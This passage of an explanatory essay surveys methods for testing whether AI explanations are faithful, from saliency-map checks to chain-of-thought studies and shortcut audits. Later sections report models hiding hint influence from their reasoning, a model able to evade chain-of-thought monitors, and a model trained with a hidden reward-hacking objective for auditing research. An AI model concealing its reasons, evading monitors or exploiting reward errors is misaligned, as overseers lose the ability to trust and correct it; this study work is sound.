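*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an earlier paper by Adebayo and other colleagues, introduced two tests that don't require knowing the right explanation. The first replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed its heat maps. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot have reflected what the network learned. The second compared the maps of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those of a normally trained one.

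Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, failed because its maps hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the classifier. A map that traces the outline of a horse looks plausible whether the classifier uses the horse or the source tag, so a plausible map is no evidence that the classifier is sound.

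Passing is only a minimum requirement. A map can change when the network changes and still misdescribe both versions.

### Deletion tests and trend tests

Another common test deletes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. A larger fall is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how testing an explanation by deleting words can mislead. A network that detects security flaws in computer code predicted with certainty that one piece of code had a flaw. Deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by either a gradient map or Integrated Gradients lowered the predicted probability by 72 percentage points, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88. Because the test counts a larger drop as a better explanation, it would rank the random choice above both methods.

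The probable reason is that deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the model reacts to their strangeness. A study by He and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using a program that detects unfamiliar inputs. The program flagged 10% of the ordinary test pictures and 64% of those with the important pixels deleted. It flagged nearly all the pictures in a related test that keeps only the important pixels, on a black background. On simple pictures of handwritten digits, deletion tests did separate better methods from worse ones. But Bolaños and colleagues found that, for their drum recordings, Shapley values ranked best by a deletion score and worst when the explanations were compared with the known locations of the drum sounds.

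He and colleagues propose three trend tests that do not damage the input. Two of them add a shortcut to some training pictures, such as a white square in the corner, and train the network to give a particular label whenever the shortcut is present.

- In the first test, the researchers save copies of the network while it is learning the shortcut. As the planted label becomes more probable, the explanation should highlight more of the square.
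- In the second, they take the finished network and add the square to a picture bit by bit. Again, the highlighted area and the probability should rise together.
- The third needs no planted shortcut. Networks change less and less as training settles down, so the explanations of successive copies should change less too.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the two trends, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.82 over the three tests on handwritten digits and 0.62 on CIFAR-10. Occlusion, which covers one area of the picture at a time, averaged 0.75 on the digits and 0.71 on CIFAR-10. LIME and an approximate version of Shapley values did worst on a collection of larger photographs. No method did well everywhere. Integrated Gradients, for example, averaged 0.82 on film reviews but only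 0.45 on the computer code, and it did poorly on a detector of malicious PDF files.

A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. In the paper's own examples, the plain gradient map scored 0.98 on the first test and −0.88 on the second. The correlation also doesn't measure how much of the square the explanation finds. If the highlighted share rose from 2% to 4% in step with the probability, the score would be a perfect 1 even though the explanation missed nearly all of the square. A white square is also easy to highlight, so success with it is weak evidence that a method would reveal a shortcut such as the direction of an X-ray.

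### Stability

LIME's explanations can change between runs, though taking more samples reduces this random variation. They also depend on how far from the input LIME takes its samples, which is harder to fix. That distance determines how large a region around the input the explanation describes, and someone who sees only the resulting list of words can't tell how large it was.

LIME's explanations are sometimes stable. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on a newsgroup message about cryptography, and it selected the same three words every time, including "crypto". They also studied COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. They had no access to the program, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk ratings. For two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same features, including race and age. The researchers considered the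 explanations trustworthy and inferred that COMPAS probably uses demographic information.

This inference is weak because LIME was explaining the random forest that imitated COMPAS. If COMPAS used information that was missing from the researchers' data but correlated with race, the random forest could rely on race even though COMPAS did not, and running LIME more times would not reveal the difference.

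Instability doesn't always mean an explanation is unfaithful, either. *Signal or noise?* compares heat maps for networks that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training all performed well, but the correlation between their maps averaged just 0.52. The networks may have relied on different parts of the recording, in which case each map could be faithful to its own network. Even so, *Signal or noise?* rightly questions whether doctors could use the maps to learn which parts of a recording generally matter.

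### What Shapley values and Integrated Gradients cannot settle

Tests like these can show that a method fails on particular models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

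Three invented models, each with a single feature, show the problem. The feature's actual value is 1 and its baseline is 0, so completeness requires its score to equal the model's output at 1 minus the output at 0. Each output changes linearly between the values shown.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score | Effect of raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
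| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.4 | −0.08 |

Models A and B have the same score, but a small change in the feature affects only B's output. The same change affects the outputs of B and C identically, even though their scores differ. Model C's score is positive even though raising the feature lowers its output, so a loan applicant who took the score as advice would change the feature in the wrong direction.

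The proof generalises this trick. Bilodeau and colleagues fix how a model behaves near the input, then adjust its behaviour further away until the feature's score reaches any value they like. Suppose that someone uses the score to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Let the sensitivity be her lowest chance of being right about any model that responds, and the specificity her lowest chance of being right about any model that does not. Then

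sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the score alone is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes that the person is asking about. The family of possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow simple straight-line patterns elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

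This result concerns the worst case, and explanations might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used each method's explanations to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but on images every method was close to guessing.

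The image results are less relevant to shortcuts than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel. Someone who suspects a source tag wants to know how removing the whole tag would change the output, and the theorem may not cover a change that large. For a model with one feature and one baseline value, the score is exactly the effect of removing the feature, because it is the output with the feature minus the output without it. With several features, the score may differ from that effect. For example, "Posting" and "Host" each had a Shapley value of 0.35, although deleting either one alone changed nothing.

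This helps explain how Integrated Gradients could do well on the trend tests and badly here. A method can be good at finding a planted square but useless for predicting how the output will respond to a small change in one pixel.

Even under the theorem, the usual methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients are reliable for extremely small changes to the input. Someone who knows more about the model than the theorem assumes may be able to draw conclusions it otherwise rules out. Anyone can also run the model on changed inputs and observe how its output changes.

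### Testing a specific question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this last option, and calculate how many runs it takes. Suppose that changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and that the output never changes faster than L times the feature. If someone tries n random values of the feature, the chance of detecting the effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a change of 5% in the feature and an effect of 1% on the output, the bracket is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so five runs detect the effect with a probability of about 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply if the features have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the researchers estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate of over 90%.

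A person who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can often test this in far fewer runs than a search through possible pixel values would take. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, swapped the laterality markers on two X-rays, which gave them a realistic alternative to test. The result showed how the model responded to those X-rays, whether or not any heat map was faithful. But such an edit tests only what someone thought to check, and an unrealistic edit can cause the same problem as a deletion test.

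Heat maps can still suggest what to test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation should contain claims that a test could prove wrong. "The model looked at the lungs" is too vague to test, but one could check the claim that replacing the marker will not change the diagnosis.

The same standard applies to features inside a model. Lee and colleagues describe a feature that researchers had found using chat-formatted text and had associated with a language model's refusals to answer. The feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text. A label can therefore fit every example examined and still be wrong about other inputs.

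### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues that when the stakes are high, people should avoid the problem by using models simple enough to read. Rudin points out that an explanation that matched a complicated model everywhere would be equivalent to that model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the data are tables of meaningful measurements.

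In the pneumonia project, researchers in the 1990s gave up some accuracy by choosing logistic regression over neural networks, but Caruana and colleagues later built a more accurate model that was still readable. Anyone could see the asthma pattern directly in that model, without relying on a separate explanation that might be unfaithful.

There are good objections to making this a general rule. A readable formula for X-rays would need readable inputs, and the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing to a radiologist. Nobody has a readable model that can do what large language models do. People can also misunderstand a model they can read in full. The formula that subtracts the brightness of the corner has only two terms, but a radiologist might still think the corner doesn't belong in it.

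Rudin's logical argument is also limited, because an explanation that is wrong somewhere may still be right about the question at hand, such as whether a detector relies on a metal token. Someone still has to check that it is right. For tables of measurements, it is sensible to try a readable model first, because this makes premise 1 true from the start and may lose little accuracy. For images and language, developers usually have to use complicated models and test specific claims about them.

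### Whether written reasons mention what changed the answer

Researchers rarely know why a language model gave a particular answer, so they add something to the question that changes the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and showed that, for example, a suggestion attributed to an expert could sway models' answers while their chains of thought never mentioned it.

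Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning a model writes before its answer, for instance by adding mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. If it stays the same, the model was probably not relying on what it had written. Models depended heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. In most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. An answer can also depend fully on the written steps and still be influenced by something they leave out, so a model also has to pass a test for unmentioned influences.

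In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied Turpin's approach to models trained to reason at length before answering. They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main result, that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases with a text hint, the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This share, the faithfulness rate, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

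The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. For the main results, another language model judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. Young also used a looser method that searched for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Main judge | Looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
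| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question includes this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor hint probably arises because the models' reasoning often mentions the professor but not that the professor's opinion decided the answer. Reasoning that notes the professor's view and then gives an independent argument for the same answer misleads a reader about why the model chose it.

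Differences in method also make it hard to compare studies. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. With four options, a model that abandons its first answer at random has a one-in-three chance of landing on the hinted one, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint would then be counted as unfaithful. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match is less likely, and by counting only cases in which the model was right without the hint.

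The final answer a user sees may be less informative than the chain of thought. In Young's study, a rough keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, though final answers are also shorter and leave out much else. Either way, a doctor who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

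These experiments measure what explanations omit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured whether explanations help someone predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments about cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain each one. Other language models then predicted the first model's judgment on a similar case, with and without the explanation. If their accuracy was A₀ without it and A₁ with it, the score is

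(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, raising the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79% closes 9 of the 30 points between them and perfect accuracy, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Any capable model can write a plausible reason for an answer, so this additional benefit suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about that particular model.

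But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all the predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It answered that the car should continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. This was plausible, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, the model answered that the car should swerve, which showed that the principle had not determined its answer.

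Even an incomplete chain of thought can reveal that a model is planning something harmful, so developers use programs to monitor these chains of thought. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor this way than earlier models and could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed it to try. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers regularly publish five indicators, including scores on a range of faithfulness tests. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of the five, but none had published all of them.

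## Finding an association nobody suspected

Even a faithful explanation describes only one prediction. To judge the whole model, somebody has to inspect several predictions, and under premise 2, at least one of them must show the fault. Researchers who already know the fault can pick cases that show it, but an auditor who has just received a model from a supplier doesn't know which cases to inspect.

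### How many cases to inspect

If a cue affects a share p of a model's predictions, a reader who checks the explanations of B randomly chosen predictions will miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴮ, assuming the explanations show the cue whenever it affects a prediction and the reader always recognises it. The table gives the chance of finding it.

| Share of cases with the cue | Chance of finding it in 10 cases | Chance of finding it in 100 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
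|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 3.3% | 29% | 97% | 90 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

Finding no cue in a few inspected cases rules out little. By the same formula, if none of the B cases showed a cue, the cue's true rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/B) at 95% confidence. This limit is 26% for ten cases and 1% for 300. A model that relies on a shortcut for a quarter of its predictions could therefore still produce ten sensible explanations in a row.

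Real explanations and readers are less reliable than this. If the explanation shows the cue in half of the cases where it matters, and the reader notices it in half of those, the reader will notice a cue that affects 1% of cases in only 0.25% of them. The reader would then need to inspect about 1,200 cases to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Researchers often avoid this problem by putting the fault in every case or showing people only the cases that contain it, as Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*. To create a more natural fault, they removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a collection of film-review sentences. A language model trained on the rest learned to treat "movie" as a sign of praise. Its performance on test sentences containing the word fell to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

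The fault was easy to notice in the explanations of sentences containing "movie", but it did not show in the explanations of other sentences. Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word, so a random sample of ten would include at least one of them less than 30% of the time.

Finding a bad reason behind a prediction is therefore stronger evidence about a model than finding a good one. Suppose that half of the models an auditor receives have a shortcut that shows in 1% of cases. If the auditor inspects ten predictions and finds no sign of the shortcut, the probability that the model has it falls only from 50% to 47.5%, because about nine in ten of the faulty models would pass too. A single prediction that clearly rests on the shortcut can raise the probability close to 100%, since one example is enough to show that a model sometimes uses a cue.

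Rejecting a model because of a suspicious explanation assumes that sound models rarely get such explanations. If the method wrongly highlights the same cue just as often for sound models, the highlight is no evidence against the model. The explanation is therefore worth checking with a counterfactual edit first.

### Choosing cases that cover many features

An auditor with time for only a few cases might do better by choosing them deliberately. Ribeiro and colleagues selected newsgroup messages using submodular pick, which maximises coverage, the total importance of the words in the chosen explanations. The invented scores below are for four film reviews, with "movie" as the shortcut. As before, a word's importance is the square root of its total score.

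| | "plot" | "acting" | "music" | "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Review B | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review C | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Review D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Importance | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The procedure chooses review A first because its coverage, 1.8, is the highest. Review B would then add nothing, C would add 0.7 and D would add 0.6, so it chooses C next. Someone with time for three reviews will also see D and discover the shortcut, compared with a 75% chance if the three were picked at random. Someone with time for only two will miss it, although two random reviews would include D half the time.

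Submodular pick is good at avoiding repetition, and the square root keeps common words from dominating completely, so a word with a hundred times the total score of another is only ten times as important. But a rare cue in a real collection still competes with thousands of ordinary words. The procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage, but that doesn't help it find rare cues, because coverage is measured by words rather than faults. In the example, reviews A and C have the best coverage of any two reviews, yet neither contains the shortcut.

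### Grouping heat maps

Coverage is harder to define for photographs because a patch of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, whereas a word is the same feature in every review. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead look for groups of similar heat maps.

Researchers first saw the source tag on the horse pictures in individual heat maps, without needing to suspect it beforehand. But the tag was easy to recognise once highlighted, and so common that ten random horse pictures would probably have been enough to find it.

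Individual maps also led the researchers to an unexpected strategy in a network that played a pinball video game. As training went on, the maps stopped highlighting the flippers. The researchers watched the corresponding games and saw the network nudging the table to roll the ball back and forth over a high-scoring switch, without using the flippers.

Nobody can look through thousands of maps this carefully, so Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups them automatically. It makes a heat map for each picture in a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and puts similar ones together. It chooses the number of groups using the eigenvalues of a table of similarities. These are numbers that summarise the table's structure.

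For example, suppose four heat maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. The usual calculation subtracts the matrix of similarities from a diagonal matrix of its row totals. The eigenvalues of the result are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2, and the large jump after the second indicates two groups. A person then looks at a few maps from each group instead of all of them.

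For the model that used the source tag, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising horses:

- the horse and its rider
- the source tag on upright pictures
- the source tag on wide pictures
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the other model, the neural network that had seemed to use the horse and rider properly. This network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of any others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

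Nobody had planted these flaws, and the aeroplane case is good evidence that grouping heat maps can reveal what a person misses. But SpRAy compares where the heat maps are bright, so a cue that appears in a different place each time may not form a group. A person also has to recognise that a group represents a bad strategy.

### Models with planted shortcuts

Finding a few naturally occurring flaws doesn't show how often a method fails, because nobody knows which flaws it missed. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues therefore planted the flaws themselves. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of arthritic knees, and X-rays of hands, which a model had to sort into five stages of growth. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class.

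To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they defined a spurious score. If c is the cue and j is the class it accompanied in training, the score is

SC = P( f(x with c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

where x is a picture without the cue. It measures how often adding the cue changes the answer to class j. If a model assigned 200 untagged X-rays to other classes and adding the tag moved 180 of them to the tagged class, its score would be 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

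They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. They used this measure to investigate three questions.

- Known cue: if a tagged picture goes into a spurious model, does the heat map highlight only the tag?
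- Cause for concern: if the picture has no tag, does the spurious model's map look like a normal model's? If so, nothing in the map will alert anyone.
- False alarm: if the picture is tagged, does a normal model's map look like the spurious model's? If so, people may reject a sound model.

The results for the hand X-rays are below. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of a picture. The second row is a further test for false alarms and compares the normal model's map with an ideal map of the tag alone.

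| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged picture: spurious model and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged picture: normal model and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tagged picture: normal and spurious models | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Untagged picture: normal and spurious models | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

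The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it, but they also tend to highlight it when the model does not. With the plain gradient, the spurious model's maps were only slightly closer to the ideal than the normal model's, at 0.65 against 0.56. For the dog photographs, the normal model's maps were closer, at 0.76 against 0.71. A reader who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not tell whether the model relied on it.

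The researchers conclude from the last row that the maps would not reveal an unknown cue. The numbers alone don't quite establish this, because the two models' maps differed even on untagged pictures, with weak similarity for every method except Guided Backpropagation. But an auditor usually has no sound model for comparison, and even two sound networks can produce different maps if they started training from different random numbers. The map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so an auditor could inspect any number of untagged pictures without learning what the cue was.

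Background blur was harder to find, even for someone who knew about it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the spurious model's maps and the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21. But another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, with no explanation for the difference, so the exact figures for blur are uncertain.

Other kinds of explanation had the same limitation. Concept tests detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave false alarms less often than heat maps. They did not detect the blur, and tests for other concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not reveal a problem. Influence functions ranked more tagged training pictures near the top for a spurious model, but someone first had to think of looking up a tagged picture. The top-ranked pictures also came from the correct class more often for spurious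 models, which could make a bad model look better than a sound one.

The researchers also tried a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts, so nobody has to think of concepts beforehand. It separated the tag from the rest of the picture in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### What people did with the explanations

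Adebayo's group also ran two studies with people. In the earlier one, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition programs. The participants saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and heat maps, rated how likely they were to recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The researchers had planted the flaws. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five models.

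| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated the background model clearly lower than the sound one. Those who saw Integrated Gradients maps gave both models a median rating of 3. Most participants noticed that the background model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it.

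The participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, including one in which the researchers had replaced part of the network with random numbers. They did so mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely used the heat maps. Checking the labels works well when a model makes obvious mistakes, but it helps little when a model uses a shortcut that leaves most of the labels right. The researchers add that people may use explanations differently in less familiar tasks, where they can't easily tell whether a label is wrong.

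All participants in that study saw heat maps, so it could not show whether the maps improved their judgment. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a control group that saw only the predictions. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious cues. Participants again rated models that recognise dog breeds, and the median ratings were as follows.

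| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation was effective when people did not know about the cue. They consider an explanation effective if it leads people to reject the spurious model, and a rating of 3 means only that people were undecided. The only median below 3 came from participants who knew about the cue and saw concept tests, which required somebody to name the cue in advance.

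The table also contains some evidence in favour of explanations. Among uninformed participants, all three kinds lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and concept tests, the normal model's rating stayed at 4, so participants distinguished the two models slightly better than the control group did. Influential examples lowered both ratings equally, which suggests that they made participants more cautious in general. Medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure, but these are consistent with the idea that explanations can make people somewhat suspicious of a bad model without showing them what is wrong with it.

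Oddly, informed participants in the control group, who saw no explanations, gave the normal model a 3 and the spurious model a 4. Warning them about spurious cues seems to have made them doubt the normal model without helping them identify the spurious one.

### Shortcuts that have no location

Some shortcuts are properties of the whole image, unlike the blurred background, which occupied part of the picture. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, studied the contrast and sharpness of chest X-rays. Both vary with the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software, so they can reveal where an X-ray came from, just as a marker can.

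A heat map is poorly suited to finding such a cue. If it highlights a lung, the network could have used either the disease or the contrast. The texture that a CT scanner gives to a whole image poses the same problem. This is an inference from the nature of the cue, since the researchers did not test heat maps.

The researchers examined the data instead of the model. They took 46,894 X-rays of healthy chests, split them randomly in half, and altered the contrast or the sharpness of one half. They then trained a network, which they called a detective, to tell the halves apart. Since all the chests were healthy, the detective could only learn the alteration.

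Before using the detectives, the researchers tested them on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health hospitals in the United States. These X-rays should contain no such shortcut, because the positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and the same months. The detectives separated positive from negative cases about as well as guessing would, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, the detectives separated the groups perfectly.

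Next, the researchers applied the detectives to other collections. In COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness detective separated positive from negative cases with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective with 0.81, although neither was trained to detect COVID-19. On three collections that medical professionals had curated, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The researchers then trained one ordinary COVID-19 detector on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford X-rays.

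| Trained on | AUC on its own test data | AUC on three outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The detector with the perfect score was nearly useless on data from other sources. Nobody had planted the differences in contrast and sharpness in COVIDx. The results show that both cues were available and predicted the diagnosis well, but not how much of the drop in performance came from them, because collections from different sources may also differ in their markers, patients and much else.

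A detective also finds only the cue it was trained to find. Zhang and colleagues had to suspect contrast and sharpness before they could look for them, and they acknowledge that chest X-rays may contain other shortcuts.

### Programs that search for shortcuts

Several newer methods use a program to suggest the cues, so an auditor doesn't have to think of them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for models that classify text. A large language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns that might act as shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for the word "never".

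The program then runs every check on the training data and keeps the patterns that are clearly associated with a label. It measures the association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. To guard against chance findings, the program keeps a pattern only if the association holds in two separate parts of the data.

An association in the data doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. UNMASK therefore has one language model edit texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another check the edits. If removing the pattern lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, UNMASK treats the classifier as relying on the pattern.

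Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. UNMASK selected ten patterns, including heavy overlap in wording for "follows" and negative words for "contradicts". The edits confirmed that BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of them, while the later RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model used the pattern in which "always" or "every" in the first sentence accompanies "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10 and an auditor who looked only at the data would have ranked it high.

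They also tried the program on film reviews, where words of praise are strongly associated with positive labels for a good reason. The program found many such words, but it classified none of the 13 it could test with edits as shortcuts. This is a useful check against false alarms, although the result may partly reflect how the edits work. An edit that removes one word of praise has to keep the review positive, so the classifier can still rely on other praise.

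The flaws in the sentence-pair models arose naturally, but researchers had described most of them years earlier. A language model's training data may have included those descriptions, in which case finding the flaws is weaker evidence that UNMASK can discover something new. In a collection of online comments, UNMASK found patterns matching six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, without access to their annotations, but it missed "male" and "female".

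UNMASK can find only patterns that someone could write as a simple check on the text. The researchers list topic and style among the shortcuts it would miss. When they applied the search to pairs of better and worse chatbot answers, none of 95 candidate patterns survived for one category of question. They note that the category may have had no superficial cues, or the checks may have been unable to express them. Finding nothing is therefore ambiguous, whether the search is automatic or done by a person.

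Chen and colleagues search inside image models, using the transcoders that also produce attribution graphs. Besides graphs for single pictures, they build one graph for the model as a whole. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t are both active) · w(s→t)

where w comes from the transcoder's learned weights and doesn't depend on any particular picture. To check that strong connections matter, the researchers switched off the ten most strongly connected features for each of 50 classes, replacing their activity with its average. The accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image model, fell from 60% to 22%. Switching off random features did not reduce it.

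To find shortcuts for a class, the method selects features that are strongly connected to the class's main feature but rarely active together with it across varied pictures of that class. In a model trained on ordinary photographs, it identified graffiti as a sign of freight cars and bird feeders as a sign of hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had already found both of these naturally occurring flaws by other means. The paper gives them as examples and doesn't report how many shortcuts the method misses or how many of its suggestions are wrong.

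The search also relies on a questionable rule, which treats a feature as causal if it is strongly connected to the class and often appears with it. Water appears behind most waterbirds, so the rule could accept a water background, a well-known shortcut, as a legitimate reason. It could also misclassify a genuine sign as a shortcut if the sign is rarely visible, such as an unusual symptom of a disease. People still have to look at the pictures that activate a feature to work out what it represents, and then decide whether the model should use it.

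In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave people a much more open-ended search. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the program that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its behaviour. The fourth team, which did not find it, could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

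This is encouraging evidence that people with enough access and several methods can find a flaw without knowing in advance what it is. But the teams knew there was something to find, whereas an ordinary auditor has to decide when to stop searching a model that may have no serious flaw. The successful teams also combined several methods, so their success can't be credited to explanations alone.

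## What the reader of an explanation has to know

An explanation can show that a skin-cancer classifier used the colour of the skin around a mole, but not whether it should have. Premise 3 assumes that the reader can judge whether the classifier should have used it.
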